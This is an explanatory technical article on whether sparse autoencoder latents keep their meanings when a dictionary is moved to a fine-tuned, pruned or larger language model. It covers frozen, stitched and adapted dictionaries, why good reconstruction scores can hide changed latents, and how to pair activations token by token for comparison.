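# Checking whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder keep their meaning in another language model

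## Sparse autoencoders and how one is moved to another model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to study what a model represents while it processes text. They also call an SAE a *dictionary*, after its set of directions, and call each unit of the dictionary a *latent*. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or legal vocabulary, and researchers use that name as the latent's label.

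Every SAE is trained on the activations of one model, the *source model*. A researcher can also apply it to a second model, the *target model*, such as a version of the source model with further training as a chat assistant, a pruned copy that lacks some of the weights, or a larger model of the same family. The SAE will still output a value for each latent, but a latent that stood for apostrophes in the source model may not stand for them in the target model, so the researcher has to check each latent.

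### From an activation to a few active latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer adds an update to this vector. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

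In Pythia-70M, a small open research model, the stream is 512 numbers wide, but the model may well represent more than 512 properties of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each property as its own direction and that these directions overlap. If so, a single coordinate of the stream responds to several unrelated properties, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE has many more directions than the stream has dimensions and uses only a few of them for any one token.

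Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, write the two halves of an SAE, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = f(x)W_d + b_d = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,W_{d,i} + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, written as a row of $d$ numbers, and $M$ is the number of latents, much larger than $d$. Column $i$ of $W_e$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which determines how strongly the latent fires. Row $i$ of $W_d$ is its decoder direction, the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$. The biases $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant vectors added as offsets. A latent fires on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero.

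Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of active latents small. The dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for the baseline.

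The function $\sigma$ is the activation rule. Its input, $xW_e + b_e$, holds one *pre-activation* per latent, and three rules are common.

- ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zero and leaves positive ones as they are.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU sets to zero every pre-activation below a positive threshold, learned separately for each latent, and leaves the rest unchanged.

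A small example shows how ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU differ. Take a residual stream of two numbers and a dictionary of four latents, whose encoder and decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with all biases at zero. Suppose latent 1 stands for apostrophes and latent 2 for closing brackets. On an apostrophe the model's activation is (2.0, 0.1), so the pre-activations are 2.0, 0.1, −2.0 and −0.1. Under ReLU, latents 1 and 2 both fire, and the reconstruction is 2.0·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) = (2.0, 0.1). This is exact, but the bracket latent has fired on an apostrophe. Encoder biases of −0.2 would prevent that but would also shrink the apostrophe latent to 1.8, for a squared error of 0.05. TopK with $k$ = 1 keeps the 2.0 and drops the 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 does the same. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced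 JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, argue for the threshold because it separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is.

TopK and JumpReLU treat a token with a weak activation, such as (0.3, 0.2), differently. TopK still keeps latent 1 because its pre-activation is the largest, while JumpReLU keeps no latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists direct control of L0 among the advantages of TopK, since the experimenter chooses $k$. After a transfer, the L0 of a JumpReLU dictionary can change, but the L0 of a TopK dictionary stays at $k$ in any model and so cannot indicate a problem. A TopK latent can also drop out merely because the pre-activations of other latents rose.

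### Where a latent's label comes from

Training does not label the latents. The traditional way to label a latent is to run the model over a large body of text, record the latent's activation on every token, and read the passages where it is highest, called the latent's *top-activating examples*. If the latent activates on an apostrophe in all of them, the researcher calls it an apostrophe latent.

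A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is too large to read through by hand, so language models now do most of the reading. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model receives samples of text on which the latent fires and writes a short description, the *automated explanation*. The explanations for their first five latents in one layer included "legal terms and court case references" and "parts of individual names, especially last names". The model then predicts the latent's activation on other text from the description alone, and the explanation's score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations.

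Such labels are less exact than they seem. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied fires most strongly on apostrophes, but it also fires weakly on other punctuation. Some apostrophes activate other latents instead, including one for contractions like "won't". Gao and colleagues warn that explanations can be too broad. For example, the explanation "all instances of 'stop'" scored highly for a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If a label like this fails in the target model, the failure may only reveal an error that the label already had in the source model.

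Despite this, there are two reasons to transfer a dictionary. The first is that training a new one can take a great deal of compute and storage. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs in its main release, with over 30 million latents between them. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In total, they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20 percent as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Few groups could repeat that whenever somebody fine-tunes a model. The second reason is that latents keep their numbers in a transferred dictionary, so people can reuse the existing labels for latent 4,071, for example, provided that they are still true.

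### Reusing the dictionary unchanged

The simplest way to move a sparse autoencoder to another model is to feed it the target model's activations without changing any of its weights. This *frozen dictionary* requires the two models' residual streams to have the same width, so it suits fine-tuned and pruned descendants of the source model.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of several models and then swapped them. They measured next-token loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE served the chat model nearly as well as the chat model's own, once they had excluded a small class of tokens with abnormally large activations. The swap failed in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights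 are unusually far apart, so an SAE does not always transfer from a base model to a chat model fine-tuned from it.

Other groups have since reused frozen dictionaries for convenience. *Gemma Scope* offered no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used those of the base model. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat model. Pruning can affect reconstruction almost as little as chat tuning does. For Gemma 3 1B, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that FVU rose from 0.011 in the intact model to 0.024 after the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights. Removing half the weights by magnitude alone, smallest first, raised it to 0.077.

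Researchers disagree about the reason for this success. Kissane and colleagues took it as a sign that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had and adds some new ones with little influence on next-token prediction. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues likewise propose in *Feature Drift* that the feature space stays relevant while the distribution within it changes. If either of the last two accounts is right, a dictionary can transfer well as a whole even if individual latents change their behaviour.

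### Stitching a dictionary into a larger model

A larger model has a wider residual stream, and the old encoder does not even accept its activations. Chen and colleagues solve this with a *stitch*, a pair of affine maps between the two streams (an affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector). Let $A$ be the smaller source model, with width $d_A$, and $B$ the larger target model, with width $d_B$. One map goes up from $A$ to $B$, the other down from $B$ to $A$:

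$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

They fit both maps on ordinary web text, training each to predict one model's activation from the other's for the same token, with mean squared error as the loss. A further penalty applies when mapping an activation up and back down, or down and back up, does not recover the original. They pair a layer of $A$ with the layer of $B$ whose activations correlate best with its own. For Gemma-2, these were layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B model.

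To run $A$'s dictionary on an activation $h_B$ of the larger model, one maps it down, encodes it, decodes it, and maps the result back up. Mapping down and encoding gives the latents:

$$f = \sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big) = \sigma\big(h_B\,(P_\downarrow W_e) + (b_\downarrow W_e + b_e)\big)$$

Decoding and mapping up gives the reconstruction:

$$\hat{h}_B = (fW_d + b_d)P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow = f\,(W_d P_\uparrow) + (b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow)$$

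Both lines have the form of an ordinary SAE. The four steps therefore collapse into a single new dictionary that works directly on model $B$, with weights

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

This is called the *stitched dictionary*, and it keeps the original activation rule, including the thresholds. Its latent $i$ fires on $h_B$ exactly as the original latent $i$ would fire on the mapped-down activation, which is an estimate of model $A$'s activation. Any change in what the latent responds to must therefore come from the difference between that estimate and model $A$'s actual activation on the same input.

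The formula also limits the rank of $W_e'$ and $W_d'$ to at most $d_A$, which is less than $d_B$, however many latents the dictionary has. This is because every encoder direction in $W_e'$ is a combination of the $d_A$ columns of $P_\downarrow$, and every decoder direction in $W_d'$ is a combination of the $d_A$ rows of $P_\uparrow$. For example, a dictionary stitched from Pythia-70M into a larger Pythia model can respond to a subspace of at most 512 dimensions in the wider residual stream, and write to one of at most the same size.

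Suppose the toy dictionary's target model has a stream of three numbers. The map down discards the third number, and the map up fills it with zero. The activations (2.0, 0.1, 0) and (2.0, 0.1, 5.0) then produce the same latents and the same reconstruction. If the larger model uses its third dimension for something the smaller one never represented, no latent will fire on it. A real stitch also leaves out a subspace, though not one aligned with the coordinate axes.

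Chen and colleagues evaluated stitched dictionaries for three pairs of models without further training. Each cell below shows the result for the original dictionary on the source model, then the result for the stitched dictionary on the target model. Added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and dead latents are those that do not fire in the evaluation.

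| Source and target model | FVU | L0 | Added loss | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B (JumpReLU) | 0.21 / 0.42 | 77.2 / 74.7 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 1.5% / 3.5% |
| GPT-2 small to medium (TopK) | 0.11 / 0.39 | 32.0 / 32.0 | 0.08 / 0.96 | <1% / <1% |
| Pythia 70M to 160M (TopK) | 0.17 / 0.52 | 16.0 / 16.0 | 0.36 / 2.16 | 5.2% / 2.9% |

In the Gemma pair, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doubles to 42 percent, while L0 barely changes. The two FVU figures are for different models' activations, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much stitching worsens reconstruction. A better comparison is with an SAE trained on the 9B model itself. Chen and colleagues report that the stitched dictionaries do worse than that, though better than random ones. They suggest that the rank limit partly explains the shortfall.

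*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models into one shared space instead of stitching each pair separately. It trains a single TopK SAE in that space on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The SAE's FVU is between 0.132 and 0.145 for those four models and 0.106 for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE and was connected only through an adapter.

### Training the dictionary further

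A researcher can also continue training the transferred weights on the target model's activations, which produces an *adapted dictionary*. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* for successive generations of a model trained on its own output. At each generation, they compare the adapted dictionary with the frozen one to distinguish damage caused by an outdated dictionary from damage that adaptation cannot repair.

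Adapting an existing dictionary takes less computation than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral-7B dictionary on 5 million tokens and matched the reconstruction of a chat SAE trained on 800 million. Chen and colleagues reached a given high level of explained variance on Pythia-160M with 30 to 50 percent less computation when they started from a stitched dictionary instead of a random one. The stitch itself took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, a little over 1 percent of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE run. Neither count includes the computation needed to produce the activations.

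The labels are less reliable here than under the other two routes, because training can turn a latent's directions towards something else while its number stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that decoder directions rotate less from a stitched start than from a random one, but this does not show that any particular latent kept its direction. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether the latents of their adapted dictionary were as interpretable as those of one trained from scratch.

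### What a latent's meaning can refer to

What a latent stands for has several parts, which Cunningham and colleagues examined separately in their case studies. They looked at the text that activates a latent, the earlier latents that cause it to fire, and the change in the model's predictions when they removed it. Their apostrophe latent fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction that the next token is "s", as in "let's". For this latent, the activating text and the effect of removal support the same interpretation.

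The text a latent responds to depends on its encoder direction and the activation rule. Top-activating examples and most automated explanations describe only that text.

A latent also has a direction in the residual stream. What this direction stands for inside the model depends on which earlier computations write along it and which later ones use it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to identify this meaning without any examples. It injects a latent's decoder direction into a language model trained to describe such directions in words, through an adapter if the latent comes from a different model.

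A latent's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on what the later layers do with it. Fine-tuning could leave a latent firing on exactly the same requests and change only how the later layers react, so that the model now refuses where it used to comply. In a stitched dictionary, the encoder passes through the map down and the decoder through the map up, and either may go wrong without the other. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that helped to switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the stitched latent did the same to one head but, puzzlingly, also acted to switch attention on.

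Firing frequencies, top examples and explanation scores all measure how a latent relates to text, so as checks on a transferred dictionary they mostly test whether its latents still respond to the same text. That is nearly all that matters to someone who wants a detector of legal language. But anyone who plans to steer the target model by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations also needs evidence about the effect on the output, which has to come from intervening in that model.

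## Why good reconstruction does not show that latents kept their meaning

Researchers usually support the claim that a dictionary transfers to another model by showing that FVU stays low, or that next-token loss barely rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, as Kissane and colleagues did for base and chat models. Both measures depend on how close the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ comes to the activation $x$. Neither tests a latent's label, which is a claim about the text on which the latent fires. A frozen dictionary can therefore reconstruct the target model's activations as well as it reconstructed the original model's, even if its labels have become false.

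### Two latents that trade places

In the earlier toy dictionary, latent 1 has direction (1, 0) and stands for apostrophes, and latent 2 has direction (0, 1) and stands for closing brackets. If half the tokens are apostrophes with activation (2.0, 0.1) and half are closing brackets with activation (0.1, 2.0), TopK with $k$ = 1 reconstructs them as (2.0, 0) and (0, 2.0), for a squared error of 0.01 each. Always predicting the mean activation, (1.05, 1.05), would give a squared error of 1.805, so FVU is 0.01/1.805, or about 0.006.

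Now suppose the target model uses the two directions the other way round. An apostrophe gives (0.1, 2.0) and a closing bracket gives (2.0, 0.1). The frozen dictionary produces the same two reconstructions as before, so FVU is still 0.006 and L0 is still 1. Next-token loss does not reveal the swap either, as long as the target model's later layers use the two directions in their new roles. Yet latent 1 now fires only on closing brackets and latent 2 only on apostrophes, so both labels are wrong.

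FVU depends on which activations occur and how often, not on which token each one belongs to. If we recorded the source model's activations on a million tokens and randomly reassigned them to those tokens, FVU, L0 and every latent's firing frequency would stay exactly the same, but the latents' labels would no longer describe the text.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap two directions this cleanly, because it starts from the source model's weights and nothing in it rewards a swap. A gradual drift in what a latent responds to is more plausible. FVU would not reveal that drift either, as long as the activations stay in a region that the dictionary reconstructs well.

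### Errors that a low FVU can conceal

A low FVU may not even mean that the dictionary reconstructs most of what the model represents. Some models produce *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

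$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for that model explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. By the formula, a transferred dictionary that reconstructed the dominant direction perfectly and missed everything else would still have an FVU of about 0.001. The effect is milder in Gemma-2-2B, where $w_1$ is 0.78 and the same failure would give an FVU of 0.22. Researchers can avoid this problem by also computing FVU outside the dominant direction, but that would not reveal a swap.

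A frozen dictionary can have low FVU even on a badly damaged model. When Wanda pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary's FVU stayed low and its L0 barely moved, from 11.4 to 11.0, but *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is guessing among, so the pruned model had almost lost the ability to predict text. Its latents may still have responded to the same text as before, with the worst damage in later layers, but the reconstruction figures can't establish whether they did.

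### Rotating the latents of an adapted dictionary

For an adapted dictionary, whose latents can themselves change in training, good reconstruction is weaker evidence still. In their study of models trained on their own output, Gupte and colleagues give a short proof that equal reconstruction does not imply equal latents. They use a linear autoencoder, which has no activation rule, as a simplified SAE. Its $k$ latents have directions of length one at right angles to each other, and these directions form the columns of a matrix $W$. For an activation $h$, written as a row, the latents and the reconstruction are

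$$z = hW, \qquad \hat{h} = zW^\top = hWW^\top$$

Let $Q$ be any $k \times k$ orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Replacing $W$ with $W' = WQ$ gives

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The latents have changed to $z' = zQ$, and each new latent may mix several old ones. The reconstruction is still identical for every activation, so a training objective that rewards only reconstruction does not favour either set of latents.

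The mixing matters to anyone who reads latents one at a time. Suppose that $z_1$ is +1 on legal text and −1 on other text, and that $z_2$ is +1 or −1 for an unrelated reason, with all four combinations equally common. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Before the rotation, $z_1$ alone is enough to identify legal text every time. Afterwards, $z_1'$ alone is enough only when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal. In the other half of cases $z_1'$ is zero and a classifier that uses only this latent has to guess, so its accuracy falls to 75 percent. A classifier that uses both new latents is still always right, because $z_1 = (z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2}$. The rotation keeps all the information but spreads it over two latents.

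A real SAE has much less freedom to rotate than the linear model, because its latents cannot be negative and only a few may be active at once. For example, if the old latents are (2, 0), the rotated ones are (√2, −√2). ReLU sets the second to zero, and the reconstruction then misses half of the activation's squared length. If every latent sometimes fires alone, the only orthogonal changes that keep all latents non-negative are those that renumber them, as the swap does. Gupte and colleagues describe the linear model as a proxy, and they claim that adaptation could restore reconstruction without restoring the latents, not that it must.

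Sparsity does not remove all of this freedom. Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, only 6.4 percent of the 50 most important latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in another run. Several latents can together rebuild the dominant direction in many different ways, as long as the other components of their directions cancel out. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the activations, the proportion with a counterpart rose to 94.9 percent. L0 and FVU outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 64.00 to 63.47 and from 0.1394 to 0.1387, so a researcher could not use either number to tell which kind of dictionary they had. An adapted dictionary starts from the source dictionary's weights, so it may stay closer to its old latents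 than these independent runs were to each other.

Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when few of its latents match those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), dictionaries with almost no reconstruction error matched fewer than 4 percent of the true features on average. The number of active latents in those dictionaries was about ten times too high, which would have been a warning sign.

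### Five generations of training on model-written text

Gupte and colleagues tested whether adaptation restores both reconstruction and the usefulness of individual latents. They started with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each of five generations, they had the current model write about 5.1 million tokens, then trained it on only that text to produce the next generation.

Any further training changes a model, so the researchers also ran a control that started from the same model and used the same number of tokens and the same training settings, but trained each generation on a fresh portion of real text. They report *damage*, the difference between the two models, which is positive when the model trained on its own text does worse than the control. By the fifth generation, that model's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

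At every generation they tested the original dictionary in two forms, frozen and adapted. For Pythia they used layer 8 of 12, with dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents and three activation rules or training schemes. In all of these versions, the frozen dictionary's explained variance, squared error and L0 steadily worsened. Adaptation removed most of the damage to reconstruction and much of the damage to L0, so judged by reconstruction alone, it nearly solved the problem.

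To test individual latents, the researchers used *sparse probing*. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts a property of a text from the average activations of some latents. The researchers used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review or the language of a passage. For each task, they trained one probe on all the latents and smaller probes on only the 1, 2 or 5 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. If the small probes get worse while the full probe does not, the information is still in the dictionary but is spread over more latents.

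In Pythia, damage to the small probes grew over the generations and was largest for the probe on the single best latent. Adapting the dictionary did not remove this damage. Probes on the whole dictionary showed little or no damage, whether the dictionary was frozen or adapted.

This pattern fits the rotation argument but does not confirm it. The small probes also got worse with the frozen dictionary, whose directions cannot rotate. At least part of the decline must therefore come from changes in the model's activations, and an adapted dictionary might reflect a model that now spreads this information more widely. The probes' latents are also selected afresh at each generation. If the best latent for recognising French were number 12 at the start and number 4,071 at the end, the top-1 probe could be just as accurate, even though both labels would have changed. The experiment shows that adaptation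 can restore reconstruction without restoring the concentration of information in single latents, but it does not measure how many labels failed.

In Gemma the results were mixed. The researchers tested layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26:

- At layer 5, the frozen dictionary stayed largely stable in both reconstruction and probing.
- At layer 12, it developed a moderate loss of reconstruction and the clearest sustained damage to the small probes. Adaptation repaired most of both.
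- At layer 19, it suffered the largest loss of reconstruction, which adaptation almost eliminated. Probe damage fluctuated without a clear trend.

Gupte and colleagues also ran two intervention tests that set selected latents to zero. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the probe's lost accuracy on profession returns. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) zeroes the latents tied to one class and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. Both models showed SCR damage, which adaptation did not consistently remove. TPP damage was near zero or changed sign in Pythia and showed no clear pattern in Gemma.

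Pythia's lasting loss of concentration may therefore not be typical. Gemma's training used a lower learning rate and a number format that can round very small updates to zero, so its weights may have changed less. The researchers also trained each sequence of models only once, so a second training run of either model could give a different result. Their error bars cover only repeated adaptations of the dictionary.

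### Pruned models and dictionary-wide scores

Pruned models show how researchers can reach a favourable verdict from scores for the dictionary as a whole. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the original dictionary with one that they trained from scratch on the pruned model. For Gemma they used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs that includes sparse probing, SCR and TPP. These are some of the results for the residual stream at layer 12, all measured on the pruned model:

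| Score | Original dictionary, frozen | Dictionary trained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| L0 | 82 | 4,659 |
| Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens | 0.2% | 81.1% |
| Probe accuracy, best latent | 0.768 | 0.748 |
| Probe accuracy, all latents | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.243 | 0.047 |

They concluded that training a new dictionary for each compressed model may be unnecessary. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the new dictionary is hardly sparse. It uses 4,659 latents on an average token, and most of them fire on more than a tenth of all text. The new dictionary needed more than fifty times as many active latents as the original to explain slightly more variance, so matching or beating it on the other tests shows little.

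Better reconstruction can also accompany worse performance on a practical task, even when both dictionaries are sparse. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and lower L0 than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text. The underlying models also differed, so the SAEs may not fully explain the gap.

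The scores in the table all come from the pruned model, so they do not show how much the original dictionary lost through pruning. They also do not show whether any particular latent still fires on the same text. The best latent for a task may have a different number in the intact model, and a latent that matters to none of the tasks could change completely without affecting the probe or SCR scores.

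A later study, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), does include the intact model. It applied frozen dictionaries to Gemma-2-2B before and after pruning half its weights. One score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's next-token predictions when it replaces the activation, where 1 is perfect. In the middle layers, this score was 0.989 both before and after pruning with Wanda, but SCR fell by about a fifth, from 0.305 to 0.240, and TPP by over a quarter, from 0.042 to 0.030. Pruning by magnitude lowered the prediction score only to 0.964, but SCR fell to 0.130 and TPP to 0.009.

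The same study warns that a prediction or reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5 percent of latents behaving incorrectly, if the others compensate. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that would be about 820, and the score would not show which ones. Reconstruction, SCR, TPP and a test of *feature absorption*, in which one latent takes over part of another's role, are together not enough to show that every standard analysis transfers, although the study argues that they are. The absorption test covers only the first letters of words, and SCR and TPP remove small groups of latents for a limited set of concepts. A dictionary could pass all four tests even if many latents outside those groups had changed what they respond to.

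## Setting up the comparison between the two models

To find out which latents changed, a researcher has to compare how each latent behaves in the source and target models. The comparison is fair only if both models process the same text and the researcher prepares their activations the same way. Otherwise, differences in formatting or scale, or a few abnormal tokens, can look like a change in meaning.

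### Pairing activations token by token

For a frozen dictionary, the protocol has four steps.

1. Choose a fixed body of text, split it into tokens once, and cut it into passages. An activation depends on all the earlier tokens in its passage, so both models need the same cuts.
2. Run the passages through the source model and record the residual stream at the dictionary's own layer. Do the same with the target model. Both models only read, because two models that wrote their own continuations would soon be processing different text.
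3. Encode both sets of activations with the dictionary.
4. For every token $t$ and latent $i$, keep the two values side by side:

$$a_{t,i} = f_i(x_t^A), \qquad b_{t,i} = f_i(x_t^B)$$

Here $x_t^A$ is the source model's activation on token $t$, and $x_t^B$ is the target model's. If the dictionary has been stitched or adapted, the new encoder processes the target model's activations and the original encoder processes the source model's.

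Pairing the two models' activations token by token reveals changes that don't appear in totals. In the toy dictionary whose latents traded places, latent 1 fires on half the tokens in each model, but the paired record shows that it never fires on the same token in both.

Most latent activations are zero, so it is enough to store the values above zero with their token and latent indices. For example, Galichin and colleagues paired activations from base and chat models on 10 million tokens, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents with 100 active per token. A full table would hold 655 billion values for each model, of which at most 1 billion are above zero.

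### Kissane and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues swapped SAEs between the base and chat models in three pairs, but evaluated each SAE only as a whole dictionary. They trained every SAE on a middle layer using the Pile, a large public text collection, and tested it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the same collection, without chat formatting.

Each cell below gives FVU, L0 and *loss recovered*. Setting the activation to zero raises next-token loss, and loss recovered is the share of that rise that the SAE's reconstruction avoids.

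| Model pair | Base SAE on base model | Base SAE on chat model | Chat SAE on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 / 95 / 98.71% | 0.39 / 126 / 98.85% | 0.31 / 101 / 99.01% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.26 / 22 / 96.58% | 0.41 / 18 / 97.64% | 0.24 / 27 / 95.75% |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | 0.22 / 39 / 95.63% | 15.99 / 219 / 25.32% | 0.21 / 60 / 99.40% |

The base SAE works as well on the Mistral and Qwen chat models as on the base models when judged by loss recovered. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is lenient because it compares the SAE against zeroing the residual stream, which does unrealistic damage (in the Mistral chat model it raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37). FVU, however, rose in both pairs, and the base SAE's L0 rose by a third on Mistral. Some latents must therefore have fired more often in the Mistral chat model, but the averages don't show which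 ones.

The transfer failed in Gemma, with a squared error sixteen times that of the mean-activation baseline. The reverse transfer, which applied the chat SAE to the base model, did even worse and activated 6,928 latents per token.

Kissane and colleagues left the analysis of individual latents to future work. They wanted to know how many features stay the same through fine-tuning, how many change, and how many appear or disappear.

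### Outlier tokens

The figures in the table exclude tokens with abnormally large activations, which ranged from 0.05 percent of tokens in the Qwen base model to 0.22 percent in the Mistral chat model. Most were the special token that marks the start of a text, and many of the rest were newlines.

These few tokens can badly distort an average. When Kissane and colleagues put them back, the base SAE's mean squared error on the Mistral chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, and its FVU rose from 0.39 to 0.68. In Qwen, FVU rose from 0.41 to 2.60.

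The outliers also fall on different tokens in the two models. In the Qwen base model they were all start-of-text tokens, but in the chat model 71 percent were other tokens among the first ten positions. A researcher should therefore drop a position from both records if it is an outlier in either model. The comparison doesn't test a latent that fires mainly at dropped positions, as a newline latent might, so the researcher shouldn't count such a latent as dead.

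### Activation scale

Fine-tuning can also make all activations somewhat larger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) observed larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A change of scale alone can switch latents on. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 and no encoder bias does not fire on a token where its pre-activation is 0.46. If every activation in the target model is 10 percent larger, the pre-activation becomes 0.506 and the latent fires. TopK is less sensitive to scale because it depends on the order of the pre-activations, which scaling can change only through the biases.

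The usual remedy is to normalise each model's activations separately, as Galichin and colleagues did. To keep the source model's scale, on which the dictionary was trained, one multiplies the target model's activations by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x_t^A \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x_t^B \rVert^2}}$$

Outliers have to be removed before computing $c$. Suppose that 998 of every 1,000 tokens have norm 50 in both models, and that the other two have norm 5,000 in the source model and 4,000 in the target model. The root-mean-square norms are then 229 and 186, so $c$ is 1.23, and the correction inflates 998 activations by 23 percent even though their norms already match.

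Whether to rescale also depends on the purpose. If someone plans to run the frozen dictionary on the target model's raw activations, the extra firings matter because they will occur in use. Running the comparison both ways is safest, because a difference that disappears after rescaling was only a difference of scale.

In a stitched dictionary, by contrast, some latents may fail to reach their thresholds even if the larger model represents the same features. This can happen because the map down to the source model minimises squared error, and predictions fitted this way tend to vary less than the values they predict.

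### Chat templates and tokenizers

A chat model normally receives text in a *chat template*, a fixed layout with special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A base model may have had little or no training on these tokens, which would make its activations on them a poor reference for the chat model's.

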